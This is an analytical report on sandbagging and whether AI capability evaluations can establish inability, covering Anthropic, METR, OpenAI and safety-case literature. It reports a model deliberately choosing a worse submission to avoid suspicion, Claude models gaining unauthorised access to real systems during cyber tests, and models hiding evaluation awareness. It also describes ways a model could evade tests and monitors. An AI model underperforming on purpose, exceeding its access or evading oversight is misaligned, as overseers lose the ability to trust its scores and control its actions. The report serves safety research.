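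When Mythos Preview wrote out long reasoning on SHADE-Arena, it completed the side task unnoticed about 3.8% of the time, compared with roughly 0% for earlier models. This figure is not comparable with February's 18% because it covers only transcripts with long reasoning. Anthropic also tried prompts telling the model to attempt only tasks it was confident of completing unnoticed. With the best prompt, the model attempted just one task and succeeded about 35% of the time. The same prompt lowered its success rate on a second, private test, so the 35% may have been a coincidence.

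Anthropic put more effort into elicitation than it had in February. It searched for the prompts that produced the most stealth on SHADE-Arena and tested a version of the model trained to comply with harmful requests. Neither significantly raised the success rate, so a poor prompt or a hidden refusal is less likely to explain the low scores. But Anthropic acknowledged that the model could still have been sandbagging for other reasons, because the model had probably recognised the tests and Anthropic had not fine-tuned it on them.

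Fine-tuning is the obvious remedy, but stealth is awkward to train. If Anthropic rewarded the model for getting past a monitor that reads its reasoning, the model might learn to beat that particular monitor and score unrealistically well. Anthropic thought it would learn more by training a copy of the model to have a hidden goal and observing it in ordinary use. The secret would then not have to be in the test prompt, where it may be harder to keep, and the model would have fewer clues that it was being tested.

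#### The answer on sandbagging

Anthropic accepted that a model with bad goals might have reason to fail the stealth tests deliberately. It gave two main reasons for thinking that Mythos Preview had not. The model's SHADE-Arena results were somewhat better than those of earlier models, as expected of a more capable model. Anthropic also doubted that the model could have aimed so accurately for a plausible score without mentioning it in its reasoning.

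The first reason does not apply to every test. Mythos Preview did worse than Opus 4.6 at keeping a password secret over a long conversation and at controlling how often it took a given action. Anthropic called this surprising, but reviewed many transcripts of the second test and found an innocent explanation. All the models tended to second-guess a decision to act, and Mythos Preview was less likely to return to its original plan.

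The second reason depends on the model's written reasoning being a fair record of its thinking. Anthropic disclosed in the same update that a technical error had let the software that calculates rewards see the model's reasoning in about 8% of its reinforcement learning episodes. This error could have taught the model to leave things out of its reasoning, and Anthropic did not know whether it had. The error also affected Opus 4.6, although Anthropic had written in February that it did not directly reward models for making their reasoning look a particular way.

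Anthropic also found one clear case of deliberate underperformance. In a test of AI research ability, Mythos Preview had several submissions that scored unfairly well, and it chose a worse one to look less suspicious. People could read this in the transcript, which supports Anthropic's view that such behaviour tends to leave traces. The case also shows that the model would lower a score to affect what evaluators thought.

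Anthropic was "moderately confident" that sandbagging had not undermined its tests, but less confident than it had been for earlier models. It gave less weight to its experience with those models because the increase in capability was larger than in previous releases. It rated the overall risk as very low, but higher than before.

### August 2026: from "very low" to "low"

The first claim about misalignment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The limitations Anthropic lists include the possibilities that these capabilities are stronger, or evaluation awareness more common, than it believes. Either would weaken this inability claim.

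Anthropic also considered sandbagging outside tests. In what it calls "diffuse sandbagging", a model does slightly poor work across many safety research tasks, so that no single failure stands out. Anthropic claimed that its safeguards would probably prevent this from causing a catastrophe if the misalignment behind it was already known or appeared only in certain situations. If the misalignment was unknown and affected most of what the model does, Anthropic thought catastrophe was only "somewhat likely" to be averted, so it relied more on the claim that such misalignment was very unlikely to exist.

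The report covered Claude Mythos 5 and an internal system called "Model 2". According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Model 2 appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, and Anthropic did not plan to release it. Keeping a model internal removes the risk from outside users but not the risk of sabotage, because its developers may be using it for research.

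Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". In a later safety report, it said it had done so because recent incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it more uncertain, not because of a new stealth score.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. The usual worry is instead that a model will behave better when it thinks it is being tested.

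The search for these incidents also matters to the inability argument. Anthropic disclosed three of them on July 30, after an automated search of about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed some transcripts, and Anthropic found a fourth incident in August while preparing material for METR. The fourth incident involved an early version of Opus 4.6 and happened in January, before the February report. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

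Anthropic had argued in February that hidden goals would probably have produced warning signs by then. The late discovery shows that an important incident could go unnoticed in Anthropic's records for months, so the absence of known warning signs is weaker evidence against hidden goals than it seemed. The discovery does not show that any model had hidden goals.

### METR's October review

In October, METR, an outside group, reviewed Anthropic's August rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR's best guess was that the risk from misalignment was indeed low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

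They also judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

These conclusions are compatible, because a reviewer can think both that a model is probably safe and that the developer's evidence would have looked much the same if it were unsafe. But METR's agreement then depends heavily on a judgement of what the models cannot do. It would no longer be justified as the models improved, and it would be wrong if they were hiding enough ability. Better evidence about alignment would make *h* smaller and so strengthen the inability claim, but Jurkovic and colleagues found the existing evidence inadequate.

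METR's review was relatively lightweight. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it could assess the argument but not add to the elicitation behind it. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the publication process.

### OpenAI and the burden of proof

In the same month that Anthropic changed its rating, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. "Critical" is the highest level in OpenAI's framework, and it calls for safeguards while a model is still in development. The burden of proof fell on the claim that Astra lacked these capabilities, so OpenAI did not have to show that Astra had them.

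Anthropic had written in April that it could not rule out sandbagging by Mythos Preview on its stealth tests, but it still rated the risk as very low. Anthropic treated the remaining doubt as a limitation on a conclusion it had already reached, while OpenAI, which used the same phrase, based its conclusion on the doubt.

If wrongly leaving out strong safeguards would do 50 times as much damage as applying them needlessly, a developer should apply them whenever the chance that the model has the ability is above about 2%. In the earlier table, a model that failed its test still had a 2.4% chance of being capable if *h* was 10%. That is above the threshold, so the developer in that example could not rule the ability out, even though a capable model would probably not have hidden it.

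The burden of proof also changes how much elicitation a developer needs. A developer that claims inability must show that it came close to the model's best performance, while one that says it cannot rule an ability out needs only a result that leaves real doubt. If elicitation was poor in the second case, the model is more capable than it looked, but the developer has already chosen stronger safeguards on that assumption.

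This approach protects against sandbagging only if the developer also has to justify its estimate of *h*. If the developer assumes that a capable model would never hide its capabilities, *h* is zero and a failed test is treated as proof of inability.

Anthropic's assessments of automated research show how much can depend on this choice. In February, Anthropic placed Opus 4.6 below the threshold despite the "gray zone". For its August assessment, it gave METR extensive private data about how much its models were speeding up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models had been low, but called it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Under a rule like the one OpenAI applied to Astra, that would have been enough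 to treat the threshold as crossed.

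## Whether a low score still supports a claim of inability

A low score is evidence of inability only if a capable model would be less likely to get it than an incapable one. The previous section's calculation left out ordinary testing errors. To include them, suppose a developer starts with a 30% probability that its model has a dangerous ability. A capable model that tries its best still scores low 5% of the time, for instance because the prompts were poor, and an incapable model scores low 95% of the time. If *h* is again the chance that a capable model would successfully hide its ability, then

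P(low | capable) = h + (1 − h) × 0.05

P(capable | low) = 0.3 × P(low | capable) ÷ [0.3 × P(low | capable) + 0.7 × 0.95]

| Chance that a capable model would hide the ability (*h*) | Chance that a capable model scores low | Probability of capability after a low score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 2% |
| 10% | 14.5% | 6% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 19% |
| 100% | 100% | 31% |

In the last row, the low score slightly raises the probability that the model is capable, because an incapable model occasionally scores high by luck and a model that always hides its ability never does.

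Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures the strength of such evidence with a likelihood ratio, which here is the chance that a capable model scores low divided by the chance that an incapable one does. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way. Without sandbagging, the ratio is about 0.05, so a low score divides the odds that the model is capable by 19. If half of capable models would hide their ability, a low score divides those odds by less than 2.

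To estimate the ratio, evaluators need a positive control, which is a model they know has the ability. They can then measure how often their procedure elicits the ability from it. Kaur finds that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report this rate. Evaluators can use the control to estimate the 5% in this example, but not *h*, because the model under evaluation may behave differently when it recognises a test.

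Repeating the test helps only against ordinary error. A capable model that tries its best would score low on three independent tests about once in 8,000 attempts. But if *h* is 50%, a model that scores low on all three still has about a 20% probability of being capable. Kaur explains that when every result depends on a single decision by the model to underperform, the results together can provide no more information than that decision does. Redwood Research similarly says that many alignment assessments with the same weakness add little assurance.

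### The case that inability claims lapse

Evan Hubinger argued in 2023 that tests without training become untrustworthy once a model understands its situation, because the model can often check evidence more easily than testers can fake it. A cautious model could treat every conversation as a test until it saw something that no tester could produce. In an example Hubinger borrowed from the researcher Paul Christiano, the model waits for the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a challenge to codebreakers. The model could check the factors by multiplying them, but testers could not supply them.

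A model that waited for such strong proof would rarely use its ability, which would limit the harm. A model that responded to something common in real use but rare in tests would be more worrying. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, analysed this case mathematically. If half of real inputs bring out a dangerous behaviour but only one test input in 100,000 does, an evaluator who runs 10,000 randomly chosen tests has about a 10% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. The evaluator would need about 300,000 tests for a 95% chance.

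Srivastava proves that better statistics cannot make up for the missing observations. If ε is the share of test inputs that trigger the behaviour, δ the share of real inputs that do, *m* the number of tests and *L* the difference in average harm between the two kinds of input, then in the worst case any estimate of the real risk has an average error of at least

(δL ÷ 4) × (1 − ε)ᵐ

With the numbers above and *L* at its maximum of 1, the error is at least 11 percentage points.

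The guaranteed error is much smaller for evaluators who can choose any input. A large gap then requires information that evaluators lack, such as a secret key. Evaluators can also avoid this limit by reading the model's internal activity. By Srivastava's formula, evaluators could use a probe that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of input to estimate the risk to within 10 points, with 95% confidence, from about 15,000 samples. But the samples must come from real use, and the evaluators must know the probe's accuracy. The blue team in the auditing game had no assurance of how accurate its probes were.

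Models have also become better at some of the skills needed to hide capabilities. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research describes models searching for grading scripts during tests. The measured rate of evaluation awareness rose from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in some experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. Hobbhahn concludes that traditional evaluations are now a much weaker signal of what models can do.

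Reading a model's reasoning may not make up for this. Joe O'Brien cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but said so in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. These figures measure how often a model recognises tests rather than how often it sandbags, so they don't give a value for *h*. But they weaken the argument that *h* must be small because a model would fail to recognise a test or would mention it.

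If a model can foresee every test, *h* depends mainly on whether the model has a reason to hide its ability and can do so convincingly. The developer must then judge the model's aims to know how far to trust its score. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) draws this conclusion in a worked safety case for an AI coding agent. If the agent can underperform on purpose, "every statement about the system capability carries an unmeasurable error".

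### The case that they survive training

Several 2024 papers on safety cases defended inability claims, but only under strict conditions. *Safety Cases*, by Clymer and colleagues, rated dangerous-capability tests "strong" for practicality and for the confidence they could provide, but "weak" for scalability. It rated scalability low mainly because an AI system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably also have some of the dangerous abilities, such as making enough money online to keep copies of itself running. An inability claim would then be false even without sandbagging. *Safety cases for frontier AI* sketched an inability argument but did not claim that it would be sufficient even for near-term systems.

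Clymer and colleagues called supervised fine-tuning (SFT) the "gold standard" for these arguments. They consider failure after SFT strong evidence that a model cannot do the task, at least by the methods in the training examples. Failure after reinforcement learning (RL) is weaker evidence. The intuition behind this confidence in training, according to *Eliciting the capabilities of scheming LLMs*, is that a model has a lot of control over its words, but the algorithm that changes its weights does not work through the model's reasoning.

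Goemans and colleagues argued that a scheming model could not get around SFT without a sudden and significant jump in ability. They suggested watching how performance changes with model size and training compute for signs of one. Balesni and colleagues listed three ways to argue that a model isn't sandbagging: it is unable to, a reliable monitor would catch it, or the developer has prevented it. Arguing that the model is unable to sandbag would be circular for the stealth and situational-awareness tests in the previous section. For prevention, they mainly proposed on-distribution SFT.

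Hubinger was more optimistic about this kind of training than about ordinary tests. He thought it would probably stay trustworthy until models were well beyond human ability, because gradient hacking would require a model to predict the effects of changes to its own weights. He made an exception for models that can edit their weights or record commitments in a database. Agents that keep notes between sessions are closer to this exception than the chatbots of 2023 were, although evaluators can remove the notes before training.

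Training lowers *h* in the calculation. If a capable model would always hide its ability on an ordinary test, but training removes the hiding 95% of the time, the probability that a low-scoring model is capable falls from 31% to 4%. After ten successes in ten trials, training could still fail on up to 26% of sandbagging models, and at that rate the probability is 12%. A low score can therefore still support a claim of inability when the model foresees the test, but the claim is only as strong as the evidence that training would work on that model.

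### A biology test and an act of sabotage

An evaluator could take 1,000 multiple-choice biology questions with expert-checked answers, train the model on a random 800, and test it on the other 200. Balesni and colleagues note that the training and test questions can easily come from the same distribution when the model answers without writing out its reasoning. Even if the model foresaw the whole procedure, it could keep its score low only by resisting the training or noticing when the test began.

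Earlier experiments support using SFT here, since it restored the performance of password-locked models on a general-knowledge exam and of a model that had resisted RL on biology questions. If, after SFT, the model in this example still scores near the 25% expected from guessing, the evaluator has good evidence that it does not know the answers. The argument for lapse succeeds only if the evaluator cannot train the model, or if the model behaves differently once the test begins.

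The result supports a claim about those questions, which may be a poor measure of danger. In *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, the biology test described earlier. An honest model could learn that shortcut in training. To reduce the problem, they used a subset of 868 questions, excluding those that three other models could answer from the options alone. Even a fair test of factual knowledge would not measure laboratory skill.

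Now suppose the developer wants to know whether the model, working as a software engineer, could weaken a company's security without anyone noticing. People can write plans to train the model on, but not the best plan for a model whose strengths differ from theirs. Training on those plans could leave the model's score below its actual ability, as with the human solutions on RE-Bench.

RL doesn't require example answers, but it still requires a way to judge the model's attempts. Finke and colleagues note that a human reviewer or a weaker trusted model usually checks safety-critical work, such as security reviews and alignment research, because there are no known answers to compare it with. In a sandbox, software could check whether an attack worked and whether a monitor missed it. That would give RL a clearer signal, but the model could still avoid trying its best attack.

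In 2023 Hubinger suggested training on weak demonstrations first and then using RL to find stronger behaviour, a combination that Ryd and colleagues later tested successfully. He expected it to work as long as the model could not tell which tasks people could demonstrate. In his example of a model that could tell, evaluators train it to find deception inside AI models, using only examples from other models, and then ask it to inspect itself. If it is deceptive, it can infer that nobody has a demonstration of its own deception, since otherwise they would already have caught it, so it can safely report finding nothing.

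The sabotage claim can also fail even when the score is accurate. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six reviewers spent about four person-months examining the safety case discussed in the previous section. They challenged its premise that a misaligned model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans to cause severe harm. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a bad software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. Both accidents involved access to an important system and a failure of ordinary checks, but no stealth.

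A low score on the sabotage task, even after training, therefore supports only the claim that the model is bad at the methods its evaluators thought of and could teach or reward. The broader claim that the model could not sabotage the company depends on its access and on an argument that *h* is small.

### Evidence that does not need the model's cooperation

The 30% starting probability also matters, and a developer can lower it with evidence that does not depend on the model trying its best. If such evidence reduced it to 5%, the probability that the model is capable after a low score would be about 5%, even if the model always hid its ability.

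#### Scaling trends

Suppose a developer doubles training compute with each new model, and its earlier models scored 20, 28, 36 and 44, all within 3 points of the trend. The next should score about 52. A score of 49 would be within the usual variation, but a score of 40 would call for an investigation. If the trend is sound, it limits how much a model can hide without attracting attention, which a fixed safety margin cannot do. In a Redwood Research essay, Clymer suggests that early sandbaggers would struggle to match a smooth curve.

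Balesni and colleagues say the forecast works only if the ability improves predictably, the formula behind the forecast is accurate, and the models differ only in size and compute. Developers often change the data and training methods as well. Some abilities also appear suddenly, so the trend can miss a real jump even when the earlier models were not sandbagging. If they were sandbagging too, the trend will be too low. Balesni and colleagues suggest testing at regular intervals of effective compute and training extra models to fill any gaps.

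#### Comparison with similar models

Models usually do better on easy questions than on hard ones, and models with similar general ability tend to have similar strengths. A gap in one dangerous area may therefore look suspicious. According to Clymer, the gap is easier to notice if a sandbagging model fails at only a few tasks, but if the model holds back across a whole field such as AI research, many engineers will be working to improve its performance.

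The comparison can make an honest model look suspicious, as it did with Yew in the auditing game. It can also miss a hidden ability, because two models with similar training might both hide it and so make each other look normal.

#### Behaviour in ordinary use

People who use a model for real work have a reason to get the best from it, and they try far more approaches than a test team can. Tests can also differ from ordinary use. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries.

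A long record without incidents can still prove little. If 1,000,000 independent conversations produce no harmful result, the rate of harmful results in such conversations is below about three in a million, with 95% confidence. Kaur shows that this sets no limit on the rate in a different setting unless something links the two settings. Few ordinary users ask for help with a weapon, and the model's safeguards may block those who do.

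Evidence from a model's use also arrives after the developer has taken the risk of deploying it. Goemans and colleagues would require monitoring, a procedure for revising the safety case and an emergency plan for taking the model offline. They acknowledge that harm could happen faster than the developer can respond, and that developers have strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a product.

#### Keeping dangerous material out of training

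A model cannot hide knowledge it never acquired. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. Their filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. One version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training set. Another used a small classifier on part of the data to keep flagged documents that were harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

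The filtered models knew much less of the targeted biology, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. On a version of the test that did not display the answer options together, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of related scientific text. The models substantially resisted this through all 10,000 training steps, which took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. Safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps.

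This slow recovery helps distinguish ignorance from sandbagging. A few examples can often restore an ability a model is hiding, but a model that never learned the material needs much more training. The distinction isn't perfect, because a developer can harden a sandbagging model against training, as Finke and colleagues did.

Filtering has several limits as evidence of inability:

- **The model can look things up.** When O'Brien and colleagues included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well. None of the defences they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with such passages.
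- **An attacker can train for longer.** The researchers acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not a large amount in absolute terms. They think good training data may be the greater obstacle, since WMDP's tests and data cost over $200,000 to make.
- **A stronger model might work out what is missing.** The experiments used small models and multiple-choice tests, so they do not show how well a more capable model could reconstruct the knowledge from ordinary biology.
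- **Some abilities have no separate source.** The researchers suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. The skills needed for sabotage overlap with those of ordinary software engineering, so a filter could not easily remove them.

Filtering can therefore strengthen a claim about the biology questions, provided the model has no search tool, but it does little to support the sabotage claim.

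### Decision rules when inability cannot be shown

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that current tests were generally not sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. A developer in that position can still decide how much doubt to accept. Kaur derives a cutoff from the costs of the two possible errors. If releasing a dangerous model would cost *L* times as much as an unnecessary delay, the likelihood ratio must be no higher than

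1 ÷ (L × starting odds of capability)

A starting probability of 30% gives odds of 3 to 7. If *L* is 20, the ratio must be at most about 0.12, so the developer can accept the low score only if *h* is below about 6%. If *L* is 50, the developer cannot accept the score even if *h* is zero, because the test's ordinary errors alone leave too much doubt.

#### Assume the capability and apply safeguards

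A developer that cannot show a model is incapable can treat it as capable, as OpenAI did with Astra. Developers had taken this approach earlier. O'Brien and colleagues quote Anthropic's 2025 statement that it "could not rule out" that Claude Opus 4 could significantly help people with basic scientific training to make or obtain weapons. They also cite OpenAI's precautionary decision to treat ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry.

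This rule protects against sandbagging because a low score no longer justifies weaker safeguards. But the safeguards also block legitimate requests from honest users, such as biologists and security researchers. If most new models receive the same treatment, the threshold no longer helps a developer decide which ones need the most attention. Users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, so following the rule may mean not releasing the model at all.

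For a model that stays on the developer's servers, O'Brien and colleagues suggest filtering out sensitive knowledge and giving only trusted users access to a database that contains it. This could reduce the loss of useful capability.

#### Limit the claim to named tasks and a set period

A developer could claim that a model cannot answer a particular set of questions after a stated amount of SFT and without search tools, and limit that claim to the next six months. This is narrower than claiming that the model cannot help with biological weapons. Clymer and colleagues propose approving a model for a fixed deployment window and reassessing it before any extension. Auditors would keep checking the safety case and withdraw approval if new evidence undermined it.

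The reviewers of DeepMind's case recommend asking how long a claim remains valid and why. They point out that developers are working to improve some of the abilities whose absence makes the model safe, such as situational awareness, because it is also useful in a product. They want a safety case to state what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

A claim of inability limited to named tasks and a fixed period is easier to defend, but it requires repeated testing and leaves all other tasks uncovered. The time limit protects against later changes, such as better scaffolding, but not against an ability the model was already hiding when the period began. The developer also needs to be able to withdraw the model when the period ends, which is impossible once people have downloaded its weights.

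#### Rely on other safety arguments

Balesni and colleagues divide the risk from scheming into three factors:

P(harm) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme | can) × P(harm | will scheme)

A developer that cannot show inability can set the first factor to 1 and try to reduce the others. If there is a 10% chance that a capable model would scheme, and a 5% chance that its scheming would get past the safeguards, the risk is 0.5%. These figures are illustrative, and Balesni and colleagues warn that such numerical estimates would currently be unreliable.

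The second factor requires evidence about the model's aims. In 2024 Balesni and colleagues thought the science was too immature for alignment to be a core safety argument, and evaluation awareness weakens alignment tests as well. The third factor depends on control, which means showing that safeguards would work even if the model tried to defeat them. Control requires constant monitoring, slows developers' work and restricts what the model may do.

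Control does not fully avoid the elicitation problem. Developers often test safeguards by having the model attack them, and a model that attacks badly on purpose makes the safeguards look stronger than they are. Balesni and colleagues therefore require a control argument to include evidence against sandbagging. Some safeguards depend less on such tests. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* works through a case in which software checks the code the agent produces, and physical safeguards limit the damage whatever the agent's ability. A developer can use such safeguards only where it can recognise dangerous output or physically limit its effects, and it must give up uses of the model where it can do neither.
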